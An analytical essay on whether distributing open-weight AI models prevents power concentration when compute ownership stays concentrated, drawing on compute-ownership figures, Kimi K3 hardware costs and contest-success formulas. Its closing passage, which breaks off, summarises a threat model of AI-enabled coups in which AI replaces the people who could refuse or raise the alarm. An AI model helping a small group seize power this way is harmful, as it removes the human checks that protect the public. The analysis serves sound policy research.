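# Whether distributing AI tools widely prevents power concentration when compute stays concentrated

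## The claim that wide access disperses power, and who owns the compute

Advanced AI can concentrate power if a few companies or governments control the most capable systems and everyone else depends on them. A common proposal for avoiding this is to distribute capable AI models widely, so that people, small firms, universities and small states all have them and no single institution can dominate the rest. The main objection is that a handful of companies would still own most of the world's compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs AI models.

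In August 2026, Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the investment firm Atreides Management, repeated on the *All-In* podcast a remark that people he trusted had attributed to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic: "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Baker thanked an Anthropic employee for a similar correction, then made a broader argument, which the Japanese site TechFeed summarised. He said that if AI is dangerous, society has only two options. It can concentrate AI in a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. Baker favoured spreading it because, he argued, bets on a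 benevolent absolute power have rarely ended well.

Amodei replied on X on Saturday, August 15 (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He called Baker's alternative a "false choice", partly because he thinks well-made rules can bind the largest companies and spare their smaller rivals. He also argued that AI's structure tends to concentrate power because of the scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's performance as its developer spends more resources on it. He thinks publishing models for anyone to download helps somewhat, but that such releases "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he meant roughly the leading AI companies and perhaps hardware makers.

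David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the disagreement more sharply. He wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side believes it is "too powerful to centralize". That wording treats distributing and centralising as opposites, but Amodei claims that both can happen at once, because models can spread while the chips needed to run them at scale stay concentrated.

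### Weights, training, inference and clouds

A large AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the model over enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the model's errors. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer or a piece of work. The developer pays the large cost of training before anyone can use the model, while somebody pays for inference at every use, and that cost grows with the amount of work. A company running ten thousand AI agents all night needs vastly more chips than a person asking a few questions.

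Most people reach the strongest models through an API (application programming interface) or an app that works in the same way. The model stays on its provider's servers, and the user's software sends requests through an account that the provider controls. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them, subject to a licence. The release usually leaves out the training code and data, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* points out, so the recipient can run the model but doesn't get what was used to make it.

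The recipient of a model also needs hardware to run it. Small models run on a laptop. The largest need several data-centre chips at once, and most users who want that much capacity rent it from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and leases them out. The biggest owners of such data centres are the hyperscalers, which in the figures below means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Of these, only Meta has no cloud business.

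### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

The industry had made its case for openness three weeks before Baker's argument with Amodei. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the text of an open letter dated July 24 and signed by more than 200 companies and organisations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the debut of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, set off the campaign, and that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models at the time.

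The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers who run a model on their own terms keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider. Their argument about power is mainly about competition. When many organisations can adapt and deploy good models, they said, model developers and sellers of clouds, chips and applications all face more competition, which keeps the gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

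Part of this is plausible. A customer can move an open-weight model from one cloud provider to another, which gives the customer some bargaining power over both. But releasing a model doesn't create any new cloud providers. The signatories seem to have recognized this problem, because they also asked policymakers to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, which would be odd if open weights were enough to disperse power.

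Anthropic published Amodei's reply on July 27. He denied having sought a ban on open-weight models and conceded much of the letter, agreeing that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs users nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". He disputed the signatories' view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote little about the balance between large and small companies, since his stated worries were authoritarian governments and misuse. But he argued that, because of the scaling laws, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and he later used the same reasoning against Baker. If compute decides which country leads, it presumably also matters a great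 deal between a company with a million chips and one with eight.

Both camps had money at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang led the letter, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. The cloud companies that signed rent out those chips, and *AI Chip Owners*, from the research group Epoch AI, notes that the hyperscalers' clouds offer open-weight models through their own APIs alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Baker's firm also signed. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Kahn, citing Bloomberg's figures, reported that its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics such as Sacks accused it of presenting self-protection as safety, and Amodei himself granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. Commercial interest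 does not fully explain who signed. Google and OpenAI did, although Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that both still depend on the closed-model business that Anthropic was left to defend alone.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI, which has the best public figures on compute ownership, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed at a standard kind of low-precision arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. They miss some owners, and real performance varies with the task, so 71% is a rough figure, but the upward trend is clearer. Over the same two years, open-weight models became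 much better and more common, yet the ownership of compute grew more concentrated.

Google alone held about a quarter of the total, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. The 29% that the hyperscalers did not own includes the Chinese companies' share and the chips of specialised clouds such as CoreWeave and of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, so it does not belong to small actors (people, small firms, non-profits, universities and small states without large compute of their own).

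Owning compute differs from using it. Epoch counts a rented chip as its owner's, so a university that rents a cluster for a month appears in the ownership data only as part of some cloud's total. The same goes for two of the most prominent AI companies in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware that they use. In September 2026 the group released estimates of use by five leading developers, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

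| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
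| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many chips were already running, since new ones take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives a reference estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, which would put the five developers' share at roughly 38%. If installation took longer, the world total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half. The rest of the compute ran many other things, including recommendation systems for advertising and social media, models for images or biology, smaller developers' products and open-weight models.

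Frontier developers leave a good deal of compute to others, and some of it already serves the small actors whom wide distribution is meant to help. But most of that capacity still belongs to the hyperscalers, and the frontier developers' share is probably growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In Epoch's illustration, if the top two developers hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This is not a forecast, and Epoch doubts that spending can keep up such a pace. Still, the demand was already visible in prices. The hourly cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and a small firm that rents chips to run a free model bids against Anthropic for them.

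These figures also suggest a correction to Amodei's account, which named the frontier labs first among those who gain when open weights shift power towards chips. His own company rents computing capacity, and according to Epoch it agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. A renter that large decides what the chips compute and can outbid nearly everyone, but the owner still sets the price and chooses the customers. On ownership alone, the hyperscalers would gain the most if models were free and chips scarce. Four of the five (all but Oracle) signed the open-weights letter, which fits Amodei's argument, though companies that only wanted cheaper models to offer their customers would have signed it too.

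Supporters of openness acknowledge that compute matters. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes frontier-scale compute as increasingly scarce and asks for a shared research institution that has it, though he accepts that even this would not match the budgets of the largest private labs. The most telling concession is in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the August 10 essay by Mark Zuckerberg that Baker had cited. Zuckerberg wants everyone to have "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability, so that people and institutions check one another. To explain how criminals with the same tools would be kept in check, he writes that police and armies will have more compute and so will draw much more intelligence "from the same models". By the same reasoning, any large organisation, including Meta, would have an advantage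 over a smaller one. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to sell additional compute by auction.

### Five premises

The two sides therefore disagree about how much a model is worth to people who have little compute. The strong claim, that wide distribution *prevents* power from concentrating, holds only if all of the following are true.

1. **Small actors obtain real use of capable models.** Permission to download a file does not suffice. They need chips or the money to rent them, and enough skill to get useful work out of the model.

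2. **That use gives them power relative to large actors.** Zuckerberg imagines a court in which one person alone has a superintelligent lawyer, and then a fairer one in which everybody does. The example works if the lawyers are about equally good. Where the richer side can buy much more of the same lawyer's time, both sides have become more able and the gap between them may be as wide as before.

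3. **They do not fall steadily further behind.** Some time passes between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in a model that small actors can get. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months, which favours the premise, and also that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", which does not.

4. **They cannot be cut off, and the gains do not pass to the owners of clouds and platforms.** A user who holds the weights is safe from a developer who closes accounts, but may still need a cloud's permission to run them. And a free model can enrich whoever sells the scarce thing that it needs, much as free parking raises the takings of the shops beside it.

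5. **They can act together.** Ten million well-equipped people do not restrain a government or a large company by existing. Someone has to organise them, and each must find it worthwhile to join in. Zuckerberg writes that empowered people "naturally compete and check each other", which assumes this premise and gives no mechanism for it.

If any one of these premises failed, the strong claim would be undermined, but wide distribution would still have some value. The weaker claim, that small actors are better off with capable models than without them, depends on little more than their being able to actually use the models on tolerable terms. Amodei accepts something close to this claim when he says that open weights help somewhat. The premises may also hold for some small actors and fail for others. A software firm with fifty engineers and a cloud budget is in a very different position from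 a person with a laptop, and the letter's references to startups, hospitals, farms and classrooms cover both.

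## Using a model, holding it and being able to train one

The first premise, that small actors get real use of capable models, is hard to test as long as "access" can mean anything from a chatbot subscription to a private data centre. Five kinds of access give users different abilities and leave them dependent on different people.

| Kind of access | What the user can do | Who can still limit it |
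|---|---|---|
| An account with a provider | Send requests and get answers | The provider |
| Open weights on rented chips | Run the model privately and keep the same version for as long as they like | The cloud company |
| Open weights on the user's own machine | The same, even offline | Nobody, as long as the machine works |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the user's own examples) | Change how the model behaves | Whoever owns the chips that do the tuning |
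| Training a successor | Build a better model without waiting for someone to publish one | Sellers of chips, computing time and data |

Kimi K3, the model whose debut set off the open-weights letter, is a good test case because it is both very capable and very large. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled it in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on July 27. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trailed two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat the others tested. Moonshot has since published an improved version, K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists it as the same size as K3, so the hardware figures below should hold for both.

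### An account with the developer

Moonshot sells K3 through its own API at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A 1,000-token answer, roughly 750 words, costs one and a half cents, plus the charge for the reasoning that K3 always writes out before it answers. At that price, nearly anyone with a payment card can use a model close to the frontier, so the first premise holds at low volumes.

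Access through an account still depends on the provider having spare chips. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot released the weights a week later, which let other companies serve K3 from their own chips.

### How much hardware Kimi K3 needs

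K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, according to the *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models. Most of them take up 4 bits, or half a byte. If all of them did, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. A common kind of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need at least 18 of those chips, or 44 top-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

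The actual download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, which raises those minimums to 20 chips or 49 cards. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists several parts of the model that Moonshot did not compress to 4 bits, and the compressed parts also carry a scaling factor for every 32 numbers. A working server needs additional memory to keep track of each conversation in progress.

Storing the file is cheap, since an ordinary two-terabyte disk will hold it. Running it is expensive because the chips need the weights in their own fast memory. Nvidia's B200 chips have 192 gigabytes each, so a standard server with eight of them falls 25 gigabytes short. A server with eight of the newer B300s has enough memory, though K3 "can barely fit" on it, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

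K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that nearly all its layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Each of these layers has 896 experts. A small component called a router scores them and sends the token to the 16 with the highest scores. Two further experts process every token, as do the attention layers, which relate a token to the text before it. Altogether, K3 uses 104 billion parameters to process each token. This is under 4% of its total, so K3 needs about one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic that a model of the same size would need if it used all its parameters.

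This sparse activation doesn't reduce the storage needed, because the router chooses experts again for every token in every layer. The next token may need 16 experts that the last one did not, and nobody can tell which until the router has run, so all 896 have to be quickly accessible. A user could keep them on a disk and fetch them as needed, but answers would be very slow. Going by the layer sizes on the model card, each token needs about 26 gigabytes of experts, which a fast consumer drive takes two or three seconds to read. A 1,000-token answer would therefore take most of an hour.

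### Renting the chips, and why sharing them is cheaper

A user who wants a private copy can rent the hardware. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, lists eight B300s at $53.92 an hour on November 12, or 32 of the older H100s at $70.40. Another vendor, Hyperstack, ran K3 for $64 an hour. These are spot prices, so the provider can take the machines back at short notice, and guaranteed capacity generally costs more. At Spheron's lower price, running a server all month costs about $39,000. A software firm with fifty engineers could pay that if it had a strong reason to, but very few individuals could.

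Moonshot's API would supply 3.6 million tokens of output for the same $53.92, so the rented server pays for itself only if it writes about 1,000 tokens every second, day and night. The API also charges for input, so the threshold is lower in practice, perhaps by a lot for programming agents, which read much more than they write. A small firm whose staff work only during the day will still rarely reach it.

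Hosts can charge so much less because they batch requests. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's active parameters from memory, and when they serve a single user, this takes much longer than the arithmetic. A server that handles many requests together can read a parameter once and apply it to every request that needs it. The cost per answer keeps falling as users join, until the chips reach their maximum arithmetic speed or run out of memory for the conversations.

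Sparse activation raises the number of users needed for batching to save much. Each token goes to 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, so a batch of 56 tokens gives each expert only one token on average, and the users share very little of the work of reading the model's weights. The large savings come with hundreds of simultaneous requests, which need more memory and more chips. This is probably one reason Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more closely linked chips, even though eight can hold it. vLLM's *Kimi K3* setup guide also gives eight chips as the minimum and advises using several machines for real traffic.

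vLLM's published speed tests show roughly how large the effect is. On 16 GB300 chips, K3 wrote 118 tokens a second for one user, or 370 with a small helper model that drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check. If a GB300 rents for the same as a B300, those 16 chips cost about $108 an hour, and a sole user would pay about $81 per million tokens even at the higher speed, more than five times Moonshot's price.

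Batching pushes small actors towards shared servers because sharing is cheaper. Open weights give everyone the right to run K3 alone, but the owner of a large, busy cluster can run it for much less, so most users will sensibly buy from such an owner.

### A model on one's own machine

Owning the hardware to run K3 means buying a data-centre server. The Hugging Face page lists a compatible Dell model with B300 chips, and servers of that class cost several hundred thousand dollars. A university department or a mid-sized company might be able to afford one. The 49 gaming cards mostly illustrate K3's size, because they would have to be spread across several computers and exchange data over slow connections.

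Far more people can run smaller models. Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits each they take up 13.5 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single 32-gigabyte gaming card with more than half of the memory left over for conversations. The owner pays a few thousand dollars for a computer, and then pays for electricity. A shared server would still be cheaper per answer because of batching, but for a model this size the extra cost of not batching is small enough that many people can ignore it.

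Small models generally lag the frontier, but the gap depends on the task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested AI agents on computer-security work. On the part that asked them to find relevant threat reports and explain their choice, the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.93, compared with 0.86 for K3 and 0.96 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The study covered only 50 tasks and used other AI models as judges, and finding a document is fairly easy for current systems. The result suggests that a person can own everything they need for some useful jobs, though it does not show that the small model equals the large ones in general.

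### Changing a model and training the next one

Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights using new examples, such as a hospital's own records or texts in a language that the developer neglected. A provider may offer fine-tuning through an account, but the tuned model then usually stays on the provider's servers. Users who fine-tune K3 can keep the tuned model. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone run, modify and fine-tune K3 free of charge, and organisations of any size can use it internally without further conditions.

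The memory needed to tune a model depends on how much of it the user wants to change. Adjusting every parameter with a common training method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must also store corrections and running averages. K3 would need about 45 terabytes, or 560 chips of 80 gigabytes. Another method uses less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, which takes somewhat more memory than running the model. With that method, the owner of a gaming card can tune a 27-billion-parameter model at home, but tuning K3 still means renting a cluster.

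Training a successor is a much bigger undertaking, and the published weights help with only part of it. Moonshot also released a technical report, software for training mixture-of-experts models across many chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Moonshot did not release the training data, and NVIDIA (2026), which also hosts the model, lists the size of the data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed.

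The South Korean model A.X K1 gives a rough idea of the computing cost. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), its developers planned the main training run around 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for about 75 days. That is 1.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at Spheron's rate of $2.20 an hour for an H100, a somewhat weaker chip. A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters per token. K3 uses three times as many, so training it on the same amount of text would take about three times the computation.

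These sums leave out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the next model in the series, lists 43 contributors, 20 of them working on data. The model also had support from South Korea's science ministry. A country, a large company or a well-funded start-up, as Moonshot was, can train such a model. If "access" includes the ability to train a competitive model, the premise fails for nearly all the other small actors in the open-weights letter.

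They will therefore depend on someone else to publish the next one. People who hold K3 can keep it forever, but it will age, and Moonshot has no obligation to release K4. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* says that the first Kimi model was closed and that the company switched to open weights after a poor reception. Alibaba has experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. Developers publish weights while it suits their business, and users have little say in when that changes.

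### A small firm with ten hosts to choose from

The five kinds of access don't quite cover a common situation. Suppose a small firm buys K3 from one of ten competing hosts, companies that run open models on their own or rented chips and sell the output. The firm owns no hardware, so it counts as an account holder. But if its host raises the price or closes the account, the firm can buy the same model from another host, often by changing little more than an address and a password in its software. A customer of a closed model may also have several sellers to choose from, but all of them need the developer's consent. The firm's independence depends on how many separate parties would have to refuse to serve it before it lost the model, and by that measure ten hosts look much better than one.

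However, the hosts may be less independent than they look. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to the model to reach an agreement with Moonshot first if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" and expects almost every cloud platform to exceed it. Hosts below it need no agreement, and Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how one company served the model from the first day without a partner deal. Hosts above it all depend on Moonshot. They are also somewhat exposed to the American government, which Interconnected argues could block or sanction a contract with a Chinese company much more easily than it could stop people from downloading a file.

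Hosts can depend on the same clouds, too. Fireworks, one of K3's early hosts, also sells the model through Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). A customer who buys it that way is still dealing with a hyperscaler. If most of the ten hosts rented from the same two or three clouds, a shortage or policy change at those clouds would affect them at the same time.

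Competition among hosts did not immediately lower the price either. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on the day of the release, and most of them charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. Prices may have changed since. A host can also add its own restrictions. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers in its terms to use the models or their output to build anything that competes with the models. The licence on the weights contains no such rule, so the firm has fewer rights as a Databricks customer than it would have if it held the weights itself.

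That file is also the firm's best protection. If all ten hosts refused to serve the firm, it could load its own copy of K3 onto rented chips, and under the exemption for internal use it would need only a cloud provider's agreement. At Spheron's November price, renting eight B300s for a week would cost about $9,000. That is too expensive for routine use, but the firm could do it in an emergency if someone had already downloaded the weights and knew how to run them.

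## The difference between greater ability and greater power

A firm that can run its own copy of K3 on rented chips has real use of a capable model. The second premise is that such use gives small actors power relative to large ones. Whether it does depends partly on what "power" means.

### Power to and power over

Political theorists use the word "power" in two ways. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the means he had of obtaining some future good (*Feminist Perspectives on Power*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). Theorists call this "power to", which is roughly the same as ability. Max Weber instead defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, and Robert Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Both describe "power over", which always involves somebody else.

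RSA's *Who's got the power?* (2012) illustrates the difference with a mountain marathon run in teams. Finishing requires only "power to", and a team that finishes takes nothing from the others. Winning requires "power over", because only one team can come first. Better shoes for everyone would help more teams finish, but there would still be one winner.

AI models give many people more power to do things. Someone who could not write software or understand a contract can now do both. The effect on their power over others is harder to predict, because it depends on what everyone else gained. A job applicant who writes a better letter with AI improves her chances if no one else does. If every applicant uses AI, the letters improve but the number of jobs stays the same.

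The two kinds of power are connected, though. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that they are two aspects of one concept, since what people can do also depends on their social relations. Greater ability often reduces dependence. A shop owner who can write her own booking software no longer has to accept the terms of the company that used to sell it to her. That company has lost power over her in Dahl's sense, although she never beat it in a contest. The open-weights letter's point about customers who avoid relying on one provider is similar, and it seems sound wherever a small actor can walk away. It doesn't apply to a tenant whose landlord is suing her, because she can't walk away from the lawsuit.

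The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought of power as a relation, and objected to treating it as a thing that people can hold in larger or smaller amounts. She was writing about domination in modern societies, but her objection also applies to AI. If a developer hands out identical copies of a model, the people who receive them may still stand in very unequal relations to one another.

### When both sides have the same AI lawyer

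Zuckerberg pictures a fair court as one in which everybody has a superintelligent lawyer. Suppose a tenant and a property company use the same AI model. Both write better arguments and overlook fewer precedents. If the improvements cancel out, the tenant's chance of winning is the same as before.

The tenant's chance of winning could also fall. Perhaps the company used to have ten human lawyers against her one. Now it can pay for a thousand AI agents, and she can pay for only one. The company's agents read everything the judge has written, try out thousands of versions of each argument and answer every motion within minutes. The tenant has a better lawyer than before, but she is outnumbered 1,000 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

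A tenant who previously had no lawyer gains much more, and many litigants seem to be in that position. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reported in November 2026 that Stanford researchers had found signs of AI use in over a third of the year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. Another study estimated that AI-generated text in federal filings by people without lawyers rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises that study for relying on AI-detection software, so the exact level is uncertain. Both figures count filings, so they show that more people can bring a case but don't measure who wins.

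Lawyers' accounts are mixed. *From Competence to Judgment* (2026), by the legal technology trade body EDRM, finds that small teams can now do work that used to require a large firm, but that large firms keep their advantages in experience, specialisation and resources. Fish & Richardson's *The AI Arms Race in Patent Litigation* points out that plaintiffs and defendants have the same tools, so AI may lead to more patent suits instead of cheaper ones. Judges and legislatures have often responded to growing caseloads by changing the rules to curb litigation (Arbel, 2025). If they do so again, the ability to file a suit will lose some of its value soon after everyone acquires it.

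### The contest formula

Economists call a situation like the lawsuit a contest, meaning that one side's success depends on its effort compared with its rival's and not on reaching a fixed standard. The usual formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If A and B stand for the resources that the two sides commit, then

chance that A wins = Aʳ / (Aʳ + Bʳ)

With more than two sides, the bottom line adds up every side's resources, each raised to the power r.

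The exponent r measures how much extra resources improve a side's chance of winning. At r = 0, resources make no difference and each side wins half the time. At r = 1, a side's chance equals its share of the resources, so a side with twice as much as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. At higher values, the side with more resources becomes almost certain to win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contest Functions* describes a contest with a low exponent as noisy, because luck and other factors drown out much of the effort.

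If both sides have the same AI model, the main resource that differs is compute. The formula then gives the smaller side these chances of winning:

| Compute gap | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 24% | 44% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 9% | 39% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 3% | 33% |

In the last row, the same disadvantage is hopeless at r = 1 but tolerable at r = 0.1. Whether a shared model gives small actors power therefore depends heavily on which contests they are in.

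The gap can be much larger than 1,000 to 1. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI was using about 54,000 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as a firm that rents 32 H100s to run K3. However, the formula includes only the compute that each side commits to the contest. OpenAI would not use all its chips against one small firm, and a company with a thousand opponents has to divide its effort among them. Comparisons of total compute therefore tend to overstate the gap in any single dispute, although a large company can concentrate on the disputes it cares about most.

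### Why r might be close to 1

Suppose two sides have their models attempt the same task, and the side with the best attempt wins. One side can run 1,000 attempts and the other can run one. If the attempts are independent, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the best, so the smaller side has a 1 in 1,001 chance of winning. The formula gives the same probability at r = 1. Jia and colleagues describe a similar proof for research tournaments, in which firms pay for many trials and submit their best idea.

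Game-playing AI offers some evidence. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A model with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones noted that this matches the best-of-many-attempts picture, but said the match might be a coincidence.

The exponent varies by game. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) fitted the same formula to Connect Four and to Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They found an exponent of 0.55 for both games and calculated about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data, somewhat steeper than his two-thirds rule implies. If these exponents held across a gap of 1,000 to 1, the weaker player would win about 2% of games at Connect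 Four and one game in 8,000 at Hex.

Those results concern training compute, so the opponents were different models. When both sides have the same model, the compute they use while playing matters more. Jones also varied this by letting the models search more or fewer positions. Ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the search. Combined with his result for training, this implies an exponent of about 1 for search too. But his searches covered at most 512 positions, and the benefit levelled off as they grew, so the experiment can't show what a 1,000-to-1 advantage would do.

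The value of r may also be lower outside games. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and make the same mistakes, so a thousand of their attempts are worth less than a thousand independent ones. Someone also has to recognise the best attempt. In Hex the rules determine who has won, but picking the best of a thousand legal briefs takes judgment, and the lawyer who picks may disagree with the judge. Persuasion, computer security and scientific research may each have a different r.

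### What sharing the model does to the odds

A better model can help a side as much as extra compute. Jia and colleagues give a version of the formula that multiplies each side's term by a factor for that side's effectiveness. Suppose the large side keeps a private model that would give it odds of 10 to 1 against an opponent with equal compute. If it also has 1,000 times the compute, the small side's chance of winning is 0.01% at r = 1, 0.3% at r = 0.5 and 5% at r = 0.1. If the small side gets the model too, these chances rise to the 0.1%, 3% and 33% in the table.

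In this example, sharing multiplies the small side's chance of winning by about ten at r = 1 and r = 0.5, and by seven at r = 0.1. People who call open models useless to small actors are ignoring this large improvement. But at r = 1 the small side still loses 999 times in 1,000. Sharing a model equalises power most in contests where compute matters little.

Under this formula, progress that benefits both sides equally doesn't change the odds. If AI makes every hour of legal work ten times as productive for both the tenant and the company, both amounts grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same.

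Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, doubted that all contests depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources, and offered a formula based on the difference between them:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

Here k plays a role similar to r. Hirshleifer thought this version suited conflicts with refuges and imperfect information, where a victor struggles to find and seize everything. In one of his examples, the weaker side makes no effort and still keeps about 7% of the prize. With k at 0.02, a value he plots, a side with 10 units of resources against 100 has a 14% chance of winning. But if both sides double their resources, the difference between them doubles too, and the weaker side's chance drops below 3%. Universal access to a better tool could therefore widen the gap in power even if everyone gained in the same proportion.

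### What the formula leaves out

Both formulas assume that additional resources always help, but many tasks have a ceiling. Neumann and Gros found that their larger Connect Four models came so close to perfect play that making them bigger added nothing. Legal work may sometimes be similar. If one precedent decides the tenant's case and her single AI agent finds it, the company gains little from 999 more agents looking for it. There can also be a floor, below which a user doesn't have even a small chance of success. In Jones's experiments, models trained with too little compute played no better than chance, and the minimum compute needed to do better rose about fourfold with each step up in board size.

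The tenant's specialised knowledge also matters. The tenant knows which week the heating failed and which neighbours saw the repairman leave, and the company cannot work this out by running more copies of a model. One might represent such evidence in the formula as a higher effectiveness factor, and some economists do give an advantage to the side arguing for the truth. But at r = 1, the factor would have to be enormous to offset a compute gap of 1,000 to 1.

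Some contests also end in a draw, and Jia and colleagues discuss versions of the formula that allow for this. A draw can matter a great deal to a small actor who only wants to be left alone. For example, a town resisting a takeover of its water company may need only a stalemate.

Much of what people want from AI does not require beating anyone. A farmer who diagnoses a crop disease or a student who learns calculus benefits even if a large company could have solved the same problem a thousand times over, so r is irrelevant to such uses. They support the weaker claim that capable models leave small actors better off. The strong claim is about preventing a few people from dominating the rest, which necessarily involves contests.

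### Exclusive access as a way to seize power

The best argument for distribution starts from what could happen if only a few people had a decisive capability, and it doesn't require small actors to win many contests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try.

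Anyone seizing power has traditionally needed soldiers, officials and experts to cooperate, and these people could refuse or raise the alarm. The argument's next premise is that AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills a coup requires, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. AI could then do the work of the people who might have refused.

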